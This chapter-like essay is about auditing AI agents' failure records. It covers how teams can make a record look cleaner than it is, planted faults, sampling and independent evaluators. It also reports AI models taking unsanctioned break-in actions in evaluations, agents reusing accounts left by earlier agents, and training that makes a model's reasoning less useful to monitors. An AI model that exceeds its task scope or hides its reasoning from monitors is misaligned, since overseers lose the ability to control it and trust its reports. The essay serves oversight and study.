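The targeting plan also gave employers less reason to falsify their injury records than the log check had. In 1981, a plant's managers could look up the national average and know that an inspector would leave at once if their rate was below it. Under the later plan, they had to report before OSHA chose the cutoff, and an inspector who came would audit the log. Employers still had an incentive to underreport, because a low rate made a visit less likely, but a falsified log no longer guaranteed that an inspector who came would leave.

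## Ways to keep the record honest

A team can also combine several methods to make a safety record look better. For example, the billing team could give the agent mostly easy tasks, leave half of its failures out of the log, and then decline to count 60% of the logged failures because the reviewer caught them.

| What the team has done so far | Expected failures in the record | Chance of passing |
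|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 14% |
| Sent most hard tasks to people | 1.38 | 84% |
| Also hidden half the failures | 0.69 | 97% |
| Also reclassified 60% of the rest | 0.28 | 99.7% |

On the normal mix of work, the agent still fails 4.8 times per 1,000 tasks, about 17 times as often as its record suggests. Lowering the limit wouldn't help much, because the record has a 76% chance of containing no failures.

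None of these steps is extreme, and a different person could be responsible for each one without knowing what the others are doing. The dispatcher may be cautious, the support clerk busy, and the manager sincere about the definition.

### What a clean record can rule out

If an agent fails each task independently with probability q, an honest record of n tasks will show no failures with probability (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when a record shows no failures. For 1,000 tasks without a failure, the bound is 0.3%.

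If only a share r of failures reaches the record, the agent needs a higher failure rate before a clean record becomes surprising. The bound becomes

q ≤ 3 / (n × r)

If a company reports only half of its failures, 1,000 clean tasks rule out only failure rates above 0.6%. To show a rate below 0.2%, it would need 3,000 clean tasks, compared with 1,500 if it reported every failure.

The correction assumes that the reporting rate is known and doesn't fall when the team has most to lose. It also can't fix task routing, because the bound applies only to tasks like those in the record. The heavily sorted record contains 20 hard tasks, and if half of failures go unreported, a clean run on those 20 is consistent with the agent failing on up to 28% of hard tasks.

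### Planting faults

A supervisor can estimate the reporting rate by planting faults. Suppose an outside engineer secretly adds 40 wrong proposals to the 1,000 that the billing reviewer reads, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. If 24 appear in the log as failures, the estimated reporting rate is 24/40 = 60%. The engineer then removes the planted faults from the count. If no real failures remain, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 / (1,000 × 0.6) = 0.5%.

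Forty faults give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. A careful supervisor would use the low end, which raises the bound to about 0.67%. The method also detects some reclassification, since a planted error that the team dismisses as trivial is left out of the count.

Airport security uses a version of this, in which software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. The method works when the planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. Suppose the billing team reports 90% of the agent's obvious mistakes and 10% of its subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The true reporting rate is 50%, but an engineer who planted only obvious mistakes would estimate 90%.

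Planted faults also deter concealment. With 40 planted errors and about 5 real ones, there is an 89% chance that the supervisor already knows about an error the reviewer notices. That is well above the two-thirds chance at which a $500,000 penalty, combined with the company losing the autonomy it gained by hiding the failure, was enough to make honesty more profitable than concealment.

Planting errors deters a team from hiding real ones only if the team can't tell the two apart. It doesn't deter the team from hiding errors that customers discover, because planted errors never reach customers. When a customer phones about an overcharge, the team knows the error is real and can hide it as safely as if none had been planted.

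### Comparing two lists

Planted faults need somebody with access to the work. Another method, which biologists developed to count animals, needs only two separate lists of failures. Over 6,250 billing tasks the agent should make about 30 errors. Suppose customer complaints reveal 12 of them, an independent check of invoices reveals 10, and 4 are on both lists. The check found 4 of the 12 errors that customers had complained about, so it seems to catch a third of all errors. Its 10 errors should therefore be about a third of the total:

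estimated total = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The two lists contain 18 different errors, which suggests that another 12 are on neither. The estimate is imprecise because only 4 errors are on both lists, and the total could plausibly be from about 21 to 51.

The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change an error's chance of appearing on the other. Large overcharges are easier for both customers and auditors to spot, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low. If the agent made another 30 errors too subtle for either source to find, the lists would not change. The estimate can also be too high. If support clerks correct an invoice as soon as a customer complains, the auditor never sees the mistake and the overlap shrinks. Failing to match an error that appears on both lists also shrinks the overlap.

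Anthropic's searches for break-ins by its models illustrate the problem of dependence. The first search found three incidents, and a wider second search found four, including those three. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, so the searches seem to have missed nothing. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner. A search that is good at finding one of them is probably good at finding the others, but might still miss a different kind of incident.

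Four known incidents are also too few to test a search thoroughly. A search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic could have learned more about its search by planting a few dozen artificial transcripts with different kinds of break-in.

### Taking choices away from the company

These estimates correct a record after the fact. A supervisor can also prevent some of the distortion by deciding in advance what the record will include.

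Random assignment can prevent anyone from producing a clean record by routing hard tasks elsewhere. Each billing request gets a random number when it arrives, which determines whether it belongs to the test. If 20% of requests are hard, a random sample of 1,000 will nearly always contain between 175 and 225 hard ones, so a record with only 20 would be clear evidence of sorting. Every selected request has to stay in the record. If the agent hands one to a person, the record should show a handover, because omitting the request would let the agent sort tasks itself.

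The company can assign tasks at random without relying on the agent for hard ones it may not be ready for. The agent writes a proposal for every selected task, while an engineer does the hard ones as usual. On those, only the engineer's version takes effect, but the agent's version still counts toward its record. Doing about 200 tasks twice costs the company little compared with six more months of review. If the company plans to end review only for easy tasks, it can draw the sample from those alone.

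The team can still influence what arrives in the queue before the draw. It might ask customers to hold complicated refund requests until the new year, or an engineer might quietly help the agent with its proposals. A supervisor who knows the usual mix of requests should notice that the complicated ones are missing, but probably won't notice the engineer's help.

The company can write down what counts as a failure before the test begins, with examples of borderline cases, and give a dated copy to someone outside. It should also register each pilot before starting it, so that nobody can run five and report only one. Someone who doesn't know how many failures the agent has should decide the disputed cases, since it is much harder to judge an ambiguous tax table objectively after learning that the agent already has 2.

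*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment had a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials and declare the main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. The fall from 57% to 8% is large enough to suggest that researchers had been choosing outcomes after seeing the data, although other things may have changed too, such as how much room was left for new drugs to improve on old ones.

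If a definition has to change partway through and the company recounts its old events, an outsider can check the recount by rereading a random sample. Suppose the company has excluded 60 events. If the outsider rereads 20 of them at random and thinks 5 should have counted, about 15 of the 60 probably should have. A recount can't include events that nobody recorded, such as the test-driver takeovers that fell between California's old and new reporting rules in 2026.

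### Auditors in Gujarat

All these methods need someone honest to plant the faults, draw the sample or reread the exclusions. If the company hires that person, it may get another favorable record. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor known for being strict could expect to lose customers.

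Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for a new system. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made several changes together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
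- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they didn't depend on the plants for money.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter such as soot and dust, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much as New York's exam scores clustered just above the pass mark.

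Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at plants in the new one. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered more than the individual auditor's honesty.

Plants that could no longer buy a good report had a reason to pollute less, and their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system. That is roughly enough to move a plant from the median to the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

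Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment can't show how well each would work alone. The back-checks were probably essential, because an auditor paid a fixed fee could otherwise save time by inventing the readings. The auditors also measured something physical that another person could measure again the next week. An evaluator's judgment about whether an AI agent is safe enough to run without review is harder to repeat.

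*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several similar protections for audits of AI companies. It calls for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, and urgent work on alternatives to having the company pay. It also proposes a nonprofit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would serve part of the purpose of the back-checks. But Gujarat had enough auditors to make random assignment unpredictable. If only a few organizations can assess the most advanced models, a developer already knows roughly whom it will get.

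### Why pilots report their own mistakes

People closest to the work often know about problems that an outside auditor wouldn't think to check for. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a program for reporting safety problems in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, through the FAA-funded Aviation Safety Reporting System.

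NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the database. The FAA promises not to use these reports against the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who filed a report within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46* limits this protection to unintentional violations by people with no other recent violations on record.

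A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it. Filing takes little effort and helps protect the pilot if a controller noticed the mistake. The reports are often detailed and frank, and have helped identify confusing procedures and badly designed equipment before anyone died.

The database still can't be used to measure how often pilots fly at the wrong altitude. NASA warns that because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports on a subject doesn't show how common the problem is. It can only give a minimum. If the FAA introduced software that caught more altitude mistakes, more pilots would file reports to protect themselves, and the count would rise even if they flew as well as before. Removing identifying details also makes it impossible to work out a particular airline's or pilot's record. Aviation's failure rates come from other sources, mainly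 mandatory accident reports and hours flown.

### When reports have consequences

Pilots are candid because their reports have few consequences for them. Under a threshold rule for AI autonomy, by contrast, the billing company can lose six months of autonomy over a single report. An organization that uses the same reports to learn about failures and to decide on autonomy will learn less, because people will report less candidly.

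Softening the consequences of reporting a failure helps, but it also weakens the test. Suppose each reported failure beyond the second adds 50 tasks to the review period instead of forcing the company to start again. Those 50 tasks may reveal further failures, so the expected delay is 50 / (1 − 50 × 0.0048) ≈ 66 tasks, which costs the company about $66,000. If the company hides the failure and gets caught, it has to restart the test and pay the $500,000 penalty, a total cost of $1.5 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of hiding the failure is 0.1 × $1.5 million = $150,000, which is more than the cost of reporting it.

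Nearly every agent would now pass. This one would finish after about 1,190 tasks on average, and one that failed twice as often would finish after about 1,730. Penalizing concealment more than failure can get the company to report, but those reports can't then also keep a bad agent under review.

The obvious answer is to base the decision to end review on a count the company doesn't control. An outsider could score a random sample of the agent's work and make that decision, while the team's own reports went to the engineers who fix the problems. The outsider could also check whether the team reported the errors in the sample, and penalize the company for omissions. This is expensive, because somebody has to check the sample carefully. But the billing company would pay for this once, and it was already paying a reviewer to read every proposal.

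A penalty for concealment can backfire if it applies only to failures that the team knew about, because the team can then avoid the penalty by not looking for failures. Penalizing unreported failures regardless of what the team knew removes ignorance as an excuse, but it also punishes honest oversights, so the penalty can't be very large.

Trout and colleagues propose separate channels for AI incidents. Companies would have to disclose severe incidents publicly, and a federal agency would run a voluntary, anonymized database modeled on NASA's database for aviation. Aviation already makes a similar separation, since the protection pilots get for reporting doesn't cover accidents. Companies would still have an incentive to describe a severe incident as a minor one. Anonymity would also be harder to provide than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies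 build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed account of an incident could identify the company responsible.

Protection can instead cover the person who reports but not the company. An operator who logs the third failure could keep their bonus even though the company fails its test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) recommends protections for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after an AI model's release. These measures address employees' fear of reporting, which the review of Britain's railways found was a cause of injuries missing from the record. They help less when everyone at the company, including the operator, wants the agent to pass.

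Regulators can also make the consequences more gradual. When Cruise misled regulators, its permits were at stake. Under its 2026 rules, California's DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, operating area, speed or use in bad weather. A company that expects a restriction on driving in fog has less reason to conceal a crash in fog than one that expects to lose its permits.

The same conflict may apply to the agents. *Deviant Machines* cites experiments in which penalizing models for the content of their visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring. A developer that relies on an agent's account of its mistakes should therefore be careful about using that account to train the agent.

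### Evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026 the largest AI developers began letting outsiders see much more of their internal records. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. METR could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval.

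The terms of review have since improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August 2026 report for METR, using only the internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, readers couldn't have known about a vetoed review, so a veto lets a company choose among reviews as it might choose among pilots.

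In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto their conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organizations. All four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

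Neither company gave up control easily. Two days before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. That worry is legitimate, but a company can also use confidentiality to hide embarrassing findings, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing.

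METR's reviews show that access to unpublished material can change an outside assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

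A second review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic wrote in its public report that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

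One estimate just below a round number doesn't show manipulation, and Anthropic itself gave METR the private version. But a reader of the public report would have been more confident than the company was. METR could correct this because it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

Redactions still limit what others can check. Anthropic declined to share METR's full report on the company's research speedup because the redacted parts could help competitors. Byrne (2026), chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for a confidential copy by December 11 in a letter dated December 4, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne argued that the risk of publication is no reason to withhold a document from a committee that would keep it private. Brundage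 and colleagues likewise suggest that some regulators should receive unredacted audits.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the detailed terms, and METR's published disagreements with the company count against the idea that it merely complies. The point about revocation is stronger, because Gujarat's plants couldn't choose or dismiss their auditors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could stop inviting it. Nobody routinely repeats METR's work either, though several evaluators at one company could eventually provide something like a back-check.

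Six people also can't read everything. Anthropic's wider search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. If evaluators read a random 3,000 and found nothing wrong, then by the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of the transcripts, or about 481,000, could still have problems. The evaluators will have to rely on automated searches, and planting faults would be a good way to measure how much those searches miss.

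Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider the top two infeasible for now. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an audit's conclusions expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding. For the billing agent, this would happen if it moved to a new underlying model.

### Counting every run

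An outside body that runs its own tests doesn't need the developer to report failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026, when it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models and then reviewed every run. AISI's *Incident Report* gives enough detail to calculate separate rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
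| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same figure of nine runs out of 43. The overall rate of 8% hid a large difference between models that a developer's own list of incidents couldn't have revealed.

The zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 7% for those 44 runs, but that pools five models. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In several runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's scope. The rates are therefore better evidence of how the models behaved in this test than of how they behave in general.

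AISI has no product to sell, so it had little reason to make the models look safe, though it does rely on developers for access. It had more reason to protect its own reputation. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. AISI published these failings along with the count, began checking its past evaluations for similar behavior and planned a review by METR. A company would be much easier to trust if it published its agent's record this way, including every run and its own mistakes.

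### Police notices and insurance claims

Once a system is operating in public, other people can detect its failures. For example, California's police can now issue traffic notices to driverless-car companies. But officers see only a small and uneven share of driving, so a company whose cars work mostly at night in quiet suburbs would probably receive fewer notices than one operating downtown, even if its cars drove worse. The notices are more useful for checking a company's own reports than for comparing companies. If many of the police-reported incidents involve problems that the company left out of its reports, the DMV has reason to doubt the rest of those reports.

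People who file insurance claims want money, so they have a reason to report a crash even when the company would rather they didn't. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) used these claims to assess Waymo's driverless cars over 25.3 million miles. The study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 9 claims for property damage and 2 for injuries, compared with the 78 and 26 expected at the rates of human drivers in the same areas.

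Missing claims are unlikely to explain that gap. People injured by a Waymo would have to be 13 times less likely to claim than people injured by a human driver, and a large company with cameras on every car is an attractive target for a claim. Luck doesn't explain it either, since 2 injury claims are consistent with a true average of up to about 7. But Waymo took part in the study and supplied its own data, so an independent insurer's analysis would be more convincing. Some injury claims also take years to arrive. A company under more pressure than Waymo could settle small crashes directly with the other driver, as Belgian motorists did to protect their bonuses.

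Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool data on AI incidents in a shared database and to ask for a structured technical report before settling a major claim. They point to the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American malpractice claims and helped doctors reduce deaths sharply. Claims would provide good information about expensive failures but little about the billing agent, because a customer who notices a $3 overcharge will ask for a refund without involving an insurer.
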